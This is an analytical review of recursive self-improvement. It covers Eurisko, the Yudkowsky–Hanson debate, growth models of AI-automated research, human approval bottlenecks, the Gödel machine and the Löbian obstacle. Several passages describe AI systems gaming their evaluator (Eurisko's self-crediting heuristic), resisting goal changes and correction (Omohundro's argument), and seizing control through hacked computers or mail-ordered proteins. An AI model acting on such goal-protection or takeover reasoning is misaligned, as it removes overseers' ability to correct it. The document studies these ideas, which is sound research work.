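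Lenat guided the program. He let it run overnight and went through the results in the morning, throwing out poor ideas and encouraging good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The victories show that Lenat and Eurisko together could find designs that human players had missed, but they are poor evidence of what Eurisko could do without him. Yudkowsky acknowledged that accounts of Lenat's results might have been mildly exaggerated.

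One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced quickly reached almost the highest possible score, and Lenat at first could not see why. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules had access to all its code, so they could also have got round any safeguard he put there. Lenat had started by giving the program almost unlimited scope to modify itself, but he had to set aside a small part that the rest could not modify, to keep the evaluator out of reach.

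Eurisko eventually ran out of useful changes, and Lenat could not get it going again. Yudkowsky attributed this to the quality of its search, which made changes either blindly or by simple rules, without the abstract understanding that lets a person solve a whole class of problems at once. Lenat thought the program had too little knowledge of the world, and he moved on to the Cyc project, in which people typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it.

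Later events support each of them in part. Language models became capable by training on enormous amounts of text, which suggests that Lenat was right about the missing knowledge. But Cyc acquired a great deal of knowledge and did not take off, so knowledge was not enough without a good way of learning and using it. Eurisko rules out the simplest version of the seed-AI idea, because its *k* was below 1 even though it could rewrite its own rules and the rules that changed those rules.

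### Little warning, one leader and goals fixed in advance

Yudkowsky expected the fast phase of a seed AI's growth to take weeks or hours, and he thought it might begin without a visible sign. In "Hard Takeoff", another 2008 post, he imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has already identified, so it would look stuck to its programmers. It then breaks into poorly secured computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. If ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and later improvements also use the added power. More computing power alone could therefore start the fast phase, without any new ideas from the AI.

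He also expected one system to get far ahead, because an AI can use an improvement to its own mind immediately, while people can't install it in their brains. Yudkowsky sketched how the AI might turn this lead into physical power. It designs proteins, orders them by email from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories and then faster processors. In a comment during the debate, Hanson remarked that this was a lot for a week-old box to achieve when it had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail. The protein route is only one example, but any sudden takeover needs a similarly quick and inconspicuous way to gain physical power, because an AI that had to build factories in the ordinary way would be far easier to notice.

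If one system gets so far ahead, the outcome depends on what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a design for a benevolent AI. By 2004 he described the technical problem as keeping a well-specified property constant in a goal system that modifies itself. He did not regard an intelligence explosion as bad in itself, and in 2002 he had hoped to bring one about for humanity's benefit.

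The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in 2008 why people might be unable to correct the goals later. A self-modifying system judges a proposed change by its current goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now values, so it has reason to resist the change and to make sure that any successor keeps its goals. He argued that systems with almost any goal would behave this way, apart from special cases such as a system whose goals include having different goals.

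The system itself will preserve its original goals through every rewrite. This helps people if those goals are good, but even a slight mistake in them will persist. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the goals to be correct before self-improvement began, while the programmers still controlled the acceptance gate and the AI was too weak to contest it.

Omohundro's reasoning assumes that the system acts on consistent goals and can foresee how a rewrite will affect them. An early seed AI might lack that foresight. It could accidentally damage its goals in the first few rewrites and then, as it became more capable, protect the damaged goals. One way to address this is to require a proof before each rewrite, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does.

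### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson accepted that AI could greatly speed up economic growth, but he doubted that a small project could improve itself in private and then overtake the rest of the world. He asked his readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Most investors would laugh at this plan, and Hanson asked why it should become credible with an AI in place of the company.

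The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the tools people think with. His team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse and video conferencing. They used their own tools to build better ones and were years ahead of everyone else. Yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

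Hanson later made the same point by comparing minds to cities. Nobody expects a theorist to discover the secret of New York and design a city far better than any other, because cities work by getting a great many details right, and Hanson thought minds did too.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse may help with some of the work of designing computers, but people still have to do the rest, and the mouse cannot invent a better mouse. He wrote that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when many inventions have made further inventions easier. In the comments on Yudkowsky (2008), *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he added that if recursion is simply present or absent, it makes no sense to call Engelbart "not recursive enough". The criticism is fair, because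 Yudkowsky needs the loop to be strong as well as closed, and he could not measure its strength. Yudkowsky agreed in the same exchange that most AIs would not take off.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson argued that people should distrust new concepts tested only on the distant future, and preferred ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone limited to such ideas could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson admitted that perhaps no one could have. His rule can therefore miss something very large, but it doesn't follow that Yudkowsky's alternative would have predicted it.

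Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether one system would pull ahead than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between competitors, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and others that narrow it, such as ideas leaking out and everyone using the same standards. He thought that farming and industry had spread fairly widely because ideas leaked. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its own next round. Much depends on whether a project can use its discoveries faster than its rivals can copy them. So far the evidence favours Hanson, since more than one company now uses its models to help develop the next ones.

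### Drexler's alternative: many services and no self-rewriting agent

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far one self-improving AI would get. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needed to build one. He divided AI research into tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, training a system and testing it. Developers could automate each task with a service, a system that does a limited job and delivers the result. A service that finds better training methods leads to better services of every kind, eventually including one that replaces it.

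On this view, improvements can still lead to further improvements, but through the whole development process, much as they do in software engineering today. No service has to understand or rewrite itself, or have goals about its own future. Drexler thought such services could in time cover every task, including creating new services, and exceed human ability at all of them.

This would ease Yudkowsky's worry about having to get a single set of goals perfect from the start, because each service has a narrow scope and developers can inspect what passes between services. But it does not limit the pace of improvement. If each round of better services brings a large enough gain in the next, *k* is above 1 for the whole collection. Somebody could also use the services to build the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

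Yudkowsky had made a case against divided intelligence eleven years earlier, in "Hard Takeoff". He pointed out that four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one person but cannot do what one person does. Likewise, he argued, a thousand scientists who talk to each other cannot match one mind that has read everything they have and can connect it all directly. If he is right, developers who keep their services separate will lose to those who combine them. The chimpanzee example shows that numbers cannot always make up for ability, but it does not show that dividing the work greatly reduces what a system can do when each part is already very capable and the parts can exchange data quickly.

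Current practice partly matches both pictures. The leading language models are general systems, which a plan built on limited services would not have led us to expect. But the work of improving them is divided among separate models, programs, tests and people, and no model does all of it by rewriting itself.

### Trained models instead of readable programs

The memory-algorithm example works only if the AI can find its memory algorithm. A language model has no such passage of code because its abilities lie in its weights, so neither the developers nor the model can open a file and replace one ability with a better one. LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* predicted that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks, which developers went on to build, than for a program designed for the purpose.

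Some of Yudkowsky's expectations have held up well. Models learned from huge quantities of code and became good at programming early, an ability close to the built-in sense for code that he wanted to give a seed AI. He also correctly expected an AI's strengths to be spread very differently from a person's. He was wrong about hardware. In 2008 he suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, but the strongest models run in data centres. An escaped model would therefore have less idle computing power to seize than he imagined, at least relative to what it already uses.

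Some people still hope to build an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's announcement of $650 million in early funding for a company of that name, sums up the company's idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code". Models can indeed code, and they can rewrite the scaffold and the training program, which are code. The weights are not code, and changing them takes a training run, so much of the feedback arrives late, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. Even with *k* above 1, the length of each round would limit progress, and people would have some time to notice and intervene. Changes to the scaffold take effect immediately and don't give people that time.

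Training also changes the argument about goals. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write the goals correctly before the first rewrite, and Omohundro expected the system to carry them over into each new version. But nobody writes a language model's goals in a form that can be copied. Training shapes them, and further training can alter them unintentionally. A model that wanted its successor to share its goals would have to influence the data, the tests or the training code. Neither the model nor its developers can read the goals in the weights, so the developers have to judge them by how the model behaves.

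## When improvement speeds itself up: the growth models

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In their growth models, the explosion may never happen, because good ideas get harder to find or because research runs short of something that better AI cannot supply. Good's philosophical critics had raised both possibilities in general terms, and the models express them as measurable quantities.

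### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers, keeps the same ovens and bakes 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of its output with respect to bakers is 0.6.

The basic model of AI progress has three main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. It rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, judging by the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Capability, *C*, is what a trained model can do. The rate of improvement is how much *A* rises in a year.

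Better algorithms change the rate of improvement in two ways. Past discoveries may help researchers make new ones, or may have used up the easy ones. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can do some of the research. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay constant, progress accelerates by itself when

*e*(rate, *A*) + *e*(rate, *C*) × *e*(*C*, *A*) > 1

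where *e*(*x*, *y*) is the elasticity of *x* with respect to *y*. The last two elasticities multiply because the effect has to pass through both links, from algorithms to capability and from capability to research. The threshold is 1 because percentage growth holds steady only if the rate of improvement rises as fast as *A* itself.

Suppose the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.4, 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The effect through capability is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total is 0.8 and growth slows down. If later models are more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rises to 1, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates with no extra people or chips.

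In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, and steady growth has needed more and more researchers. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when they exclude the contribution of more capable AI to research. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on how large that contribution is.

### Three kinds of growth

A simpler version shows what happens on either side of the threshold. Let *p* stand for the whole left-hand side of the condition and assume that it never changes. If *A* starts at 1 and the rate of improvement equals *A*ᵖ, the results are these:

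| *p* | *A* at time *t* | Time for first fourfold rise | Time for second | Time for third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | *e*ᵗ | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With *p* = 0.5, *A* reaches 36 at *t* = 10. By then growth has slowed from 100% per unit of time to about 17%, but *A* still eventually passes any number. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, by contrast, a *k* below 1 keeps the total finite. With *p* = 1, percentage growth is constant and *A* reaches about 22,000 at *t* = 10.

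With *p* = 1.5, each fourfold rise takes half as long as the one before. The times 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2, so *A* is 400 at *t* = 1.9, 40,000 at *t* = 1.99 and infinite at *t* = 2. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice *p* would have to fall before *t* = 2, and the important question is how large *A* gets before it does.

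Good claimed only that progress would reach unprecedented speed, and steady exponential growth at a high enough rate would achieve that. His claim could therefore be true even if progress never meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

Elasticities change in practice, so acceleration this year does not guarantee acceleration next year. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts initially use the same amount of computing power, reducing one part's use to zero only halves the total, and the feedback fades as the total approaches that limit. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, chip code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve only twofold.

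A growth spurt is likely, starting where AI is most useful and ending when the other parts hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work.

### What a human approval step does to the pace

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, and a person spends one of them deciding whether to accept the result. If AI makes the other nine days of work ten times faster, the cycle takes 1.9 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the whole cycle is only about 9.2 times faster. Because the review still takes one day, the cycle can never become more than ten times faster.

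This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning in 1967 to programs that can run only partly in parallel. If nobody can speed up a share *h* of the cycle and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar cap on research when computing power is unlimited but people must still do a fixed share of the tasks. If that share is a tenth and extra work on the automated tasks cannot replace human work at all (an elasticity of substitution of 0), research capacity can reach ten times what people could manage alone. The cap is higher if the extra work can partly make up for scarce human work, rising to a hundred times at an elasticity of 0.5.

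The economist Jones (2025) likewise concludes that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs and the strength of the bottlenecks, as well as on how productive the AI is. A required approval is the strictest kind of bottleneck, because no amount of extra AI research can replace the reviewer's decision.

Approval also stops *A* from reaching infinity in the example with *p* = 1.5. Suppose research pauses after every fourfold rise while people spend 0.1 units of time on approval. A millionfold gain, or ten fourfold rises, then takes about 3 units of time instead of 2. After that, nearly all the time is spent on approval, and *A* grows fourfold about every 0.1 units, which is exponential growth. A reviewer who approves every change therefore keeps growth finite but still extremely fast. To slow it further, the reviewer would have to reject some changes, take longer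 to review them, or allow less change between approvals.

The cap also depends on the review staying slow. If an AI assistant halves the review time, the maximum gain rises from tenfold to twentyfold. If AI speeds up the review as much as everything else, or if the company drops it, the review no longer caps the gain and the pace depends on other bottlenecks.

The faster and more capable a company's AI becomes, the more tempting it is to drop the review that serves as the acceptance gate. When the other work runs ten times faster, dropping the review raises the overall speedup from 5.3 to about 11. When the other work runs a hundred times faster, dropping the review raises the speedup from 9.2 to about 111.

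### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues rearranged their condition so that they could estimate it from published data. In the new form, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

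They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The way scores have risen with the computing power used in training implies a value of about 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms, if better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power does.

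The product then exceeds 1 only if the response of research effort to capability is above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research more than about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the baseline. Anthropic released it in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

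On these figures, growth would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. But the fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made a separate estimate based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce. He argues in METR's *Notes* that the gain from coding agents is plausibly more than twofold. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point.

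The threshold is uncertain too. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. That estimate would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The threshold would rise again if research effort has also grown faster than they assumed, and it may well have. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

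Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% is likely rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect of a point. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July 2026 note on the paper, they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether AI has crossed the threshold.

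Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This finding does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because companies were also adding researchers and chips.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect of AI in public records of discoveries. By August 2026, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but METR saw no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. Of the three, optimisations are the closest to algorithmic efficiency, but AI companies may be keeping their own optimisations secret. Measurements from inside a laboratory, such as Anthropic's, are more direct.

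Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests one reason for the slower progress in optimisation. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns from paying people to do the same work fell much more slowly.

### The dispute over computing power

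AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If more research effort cannot make up for a shortage of chips, a company with millions of automated researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. Using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity of substitution above 1 would mean that extra research labour can make up for scarce chips, while a value below 1 would mean that scarce chips limit how much extra labour can achieve.

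The first model counts all research computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace chips. The second counts only the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the second model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

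The first estimate makes an explosion through software alone plausible. Under the second, an explosion would require past discoveries to speed up new discoveries so strongly that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider such a strong effect fairly implausible.

They cannot decide between the two from their data. They had the ratio of research to training computing power for only one company in one year, and assumed it held everywhere. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

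*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that better software alone could be enough for an intelligence explosion. It starts with the objection Forethought considers strongest. If AI research resembled the industries that economists have studied, progress on a fixed stock of chips could never go more than about 2 to 100 times faster than today, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. An estimate from American manufacturing implies a maximum of about six times today's pace. Amdahl's law gives the twofold limit if half of the work cannot be sped up.

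Forethought thinks these limits are too low for AI. The economic estimates describe what happens when a business adds workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Forethought also points out that a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

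Experiments that use less compute do not help if researchers learn only from experiments close in size to the largest models. Forethought replies that experiments of that size have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that researchers do not strictly depend on such large experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since the total supply was growing throughout.

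Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic advances have helped mostly at large scale. If that continues, new algorithms may be of limited use until companies have more chips. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because chips were becoming plentiful, and they might find other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large software explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training power in less than a year without new hardware. Effective training power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Forethought expects chips to become a serious bottleneck only after several tenfold increases.

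Ho and Whitfill (2025) raise further doubt in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. About two thirds of research spending at AI companies goes on computing power. They calculate that, even if labour can partly replace chips, a fixed supply of computing power would cut the return to research by a factor of three, putting all their estimates below the threshold of 1. They also consider the underlying data poor. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their discoveries, which would directly test the disputed role of computing power.

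The supply of chips can grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Anything that slows investment would weaken this loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

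### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11, and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

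Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen AI progress up close, but people who already believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics said their culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can hurt a career.

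Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited took part. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and professional contacts. The sample probably overrepresents people interested in the subject. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons informed researchers give, but they cannot show what share of all AI researchers hold each view. They also predate the AI advances of 2026.

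Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described the interviews as a survey in which all but two experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. That claim is stronger than the actual finding, which was that two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion in terms of exponential growth, so participants who expected one were not necessarily predicting the infinite growth that Cunningham and colleagues mean by the term.

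One company researcher thought human time would stop limiting progress once models could judge their own answers. A professor expected that when AI could carry out whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

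## The Gödel machine and AERA: two designs with limits built in

The Gödel machine and AERA are designs for self-improving systems in which no person reviews the changes. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite almost all of itself, but each change requires a proof, which is a very strict test. AERA, which a European team built and tested ten years later, can change only some of its parts, but it makes small changes to them without proof and keeps the ones that work.

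### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with two parts running side by side. An ordinary problem solver deals with the outside world, perhaps badly at first, while a proof searcher looks for better versions of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

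The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements that the designers write in advance and the machine takes as true. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the costs and rewards of actions, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also state the goal, in the form of a utility function that assigns a number to every situation the machine could be in. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

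*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *E* is the expected value, *s* is the state of the machine (including its program), *Env* is the state of its environment, *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and *T* is the machine's last moment. The function also accounts for the time and computing power used to search for proofs.

A rewrite happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs a small program called a proof technique, which can read any part of the machine and writes down a candidate for the new program.
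2. The proof technique builds a proof line by line. It can add only an axiom, a conclusion that follows from earlier lines, or a fact it has read from the machine's own memory, so an invalid line cannot get in.
3. A checking routine compares the latest line with the theorem the machine needs, which is that *u* will be higher if the machine switches to the new program at a stated time than if it keeps the present one.
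4. If the line matches and the stated time has not passed, the routine sets a switch from 0 to 1 and hands control to the new program.

Nothing else can set the switch, and no step requires human input. The new program can then overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

### What the optimality theorem says

A machine that takes the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. Schmidhuber answers that keeping the present program includes continuing to search, so the required theorem already accounts for later discoveries.

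Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn two units an hour, or 2,000 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If it instead kept searching for 100 hours, it would find a program that earns three units an hour, for a total of 100 + 2,700 = 2,800. The rewrite is worse than waiting, so the machine cannot prove that it is better if its axioms are true. A version of the rewrite that left the searcher running would earn 200 + 2,700 = 2,900, so the machine should accept that version as soon as it proves that switching is better than waiting.

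Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but only in the sense that making it is better than waiting for anything the present searcher would find later. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also assumes that the designers can write the goal as a formula and that the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction). The machine could prove anything from inconsistent axioms, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

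Consistent axioms can still be false. If the designers state that a robot's battery lasts ten hours but it lasts eight, the robot may correctly prove that a nine-hour trip is worthwhile and then run out of power on the way home.

The Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. This rule formalises Omohundro's argument that a system will protect its present goals. It stops the machine from giving itself an easier goal and collecting imaginary rewards, but also from correcting a goal that its designers got wrong, unless the correction scores better under the wrong goal.

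Schmidhuber set few other limits. If pressing a lever forever brought the greatest reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher because further searching would waste time. If it would run for a hundred years and had a hard problem to solve, it might spend ten years building faster hardware.

### Why no full version has run

The initial proof searcher divides its time among all possible proof techniques, giving more to shorter ones. Schmidhuber proved that the searcher is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, however hard the problem, but that factor can be enormous. In a language with ten instructions, a technique twenty instructions long receives about 1/10²⁰ of the time. A proof that this technique could produce in one second might take the searcher more than 200 times the age of the universe.

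The Gödel machine is supposed to speed up its own slow proof searcher, but it has to use that slow searcher to find the first proof. Designers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, so the machine does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which theorems these should be.

In 2013 Nivel and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, reported that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine or designed a starting program and utility function general enough for realistic tasks. They argued that finding good candidate rewrites would require either great foresight from the programmer or a search too large to carry out. Each proof would also have to cover the effects of all later rewrites, which they considered extremely hard. Bas Steunebrink, a colleague of Schmidhuber's at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, was working on an implementation when MIRI interviewed him that October.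 No full version has run since, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replace the proof with a benchmark score.

Even with unlimited computing power, the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's reply that people could not do much about such an improvement either is unconvincing, because people adopt unproved improvements all the time. Karpathy's overnight agent kept changes because they lowered an error score, and hardly any advance in AI so far has come with a proof that it would be useful.

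### The self-trust problem

A machine faces a further difficulty when it has to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it builds similar or better versions of itself, which then build further versions. The first agent needs some reason to trust the whole series.

A hypothetical machine opens a floodgate only after proving that doing so is safe. It has the option of handing control to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and rules of proof, together called *T*. It can prove that the successor won't open the gate unless *T* proves that doing so is safe. To approve the successor, it must also prove that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. This requirement looks harmless because the machine already relies on *T* for everything it does.

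In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that such a proof is almost never available. For any statement *φ*, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*", then *T* already proves *φ*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement.

Let *φ* be "opening the gate is safe", and assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*". Gödel's method gives a sentence *S* that means "if *T* proves *S*, then *φ*".

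1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* can also prove that it proves *S*.
2. *S* states that *φ* follows from this, so *T* proves *φ*.
3. By the assumption of trust, *φ* is true.
4. So if *T* proves *S*, then *φ*. *T* can go through this reasoning itself, and the conclusion is *S*, so *T* has now proved *S*.
5. *T* can verify that it has proved *S*, and *φ* follows.

Nobody has inspected the gate. The same steps would also prove that opening it is unsafe, so a system that assumed that every statement it can prove is true would contradict itself.

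Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to self-modifying agents in 2013 and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their finding for a series of agents, each of which builds the next only after proving that doing so serves a goal. An agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own, meaning it proves fewer statements. A successor might still be faster and more skilful, but each replacement would lose some logical strength. Designers could start with a theory strong enough for ten replacements, but the tenth successor could not approve an eleventh in the same way.

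For the Gödel machine, the obstacle matters most when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are real improvements, and the machine cannot prove in general that its own proofs lead to true conclusions. The optimality theorem does not help, because it relies on our assumption that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. A faster problem solver is easier to justify because its benefits come directly from the task.

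### Partial remedies for the self-trust problem

One remedy is to restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that may search for proofs but may not act. The first agent can then judge each result separately instead of approving all the successor's future decisions in advance. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. A narrow scope would therefore help the machine trust its successor and help people control it.

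Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects most of the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's argument needs several principles together, including the principle in step 1 that a system which proves something can also prove that it has done so. A logic that lacks one of these principles can avoid the obstacle, and the paper presents two that do. They model how an agent could reason about itself consistently, but nobody has yet built a self-improving system on them.

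Agents might also accept high probability instead of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Avoiding the obstacle does not by itself give an agent good reason to trust its successor, and Demski and colleagues sketch some first results on when expected-utility maximisers would preserve their own properties. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a system could plausibly trust its own estimates if it can revise them when new arguments appear. Such a system can be wrong, so this remedy gives up the certainty that made proof attractive as a test for accepting changes.

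### AERA: learning from failed predictions

The phrase "bounded recursive self-improvement" comes from the title of a 2013 report by Nivel and colleagues on AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. They wanted controllers for machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. These controllers would have to act in real time on incomplete knowledge, so they could not wait for proofs.

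AERA starts from a seed, a small amount of knowledge and code written by its designers. The seed includes drives, which are permanent top-level goals or constraints. A drive can be as vague as "keep operating successfully", which no sensor can detect, so the designers also write top-level models that connect it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner.

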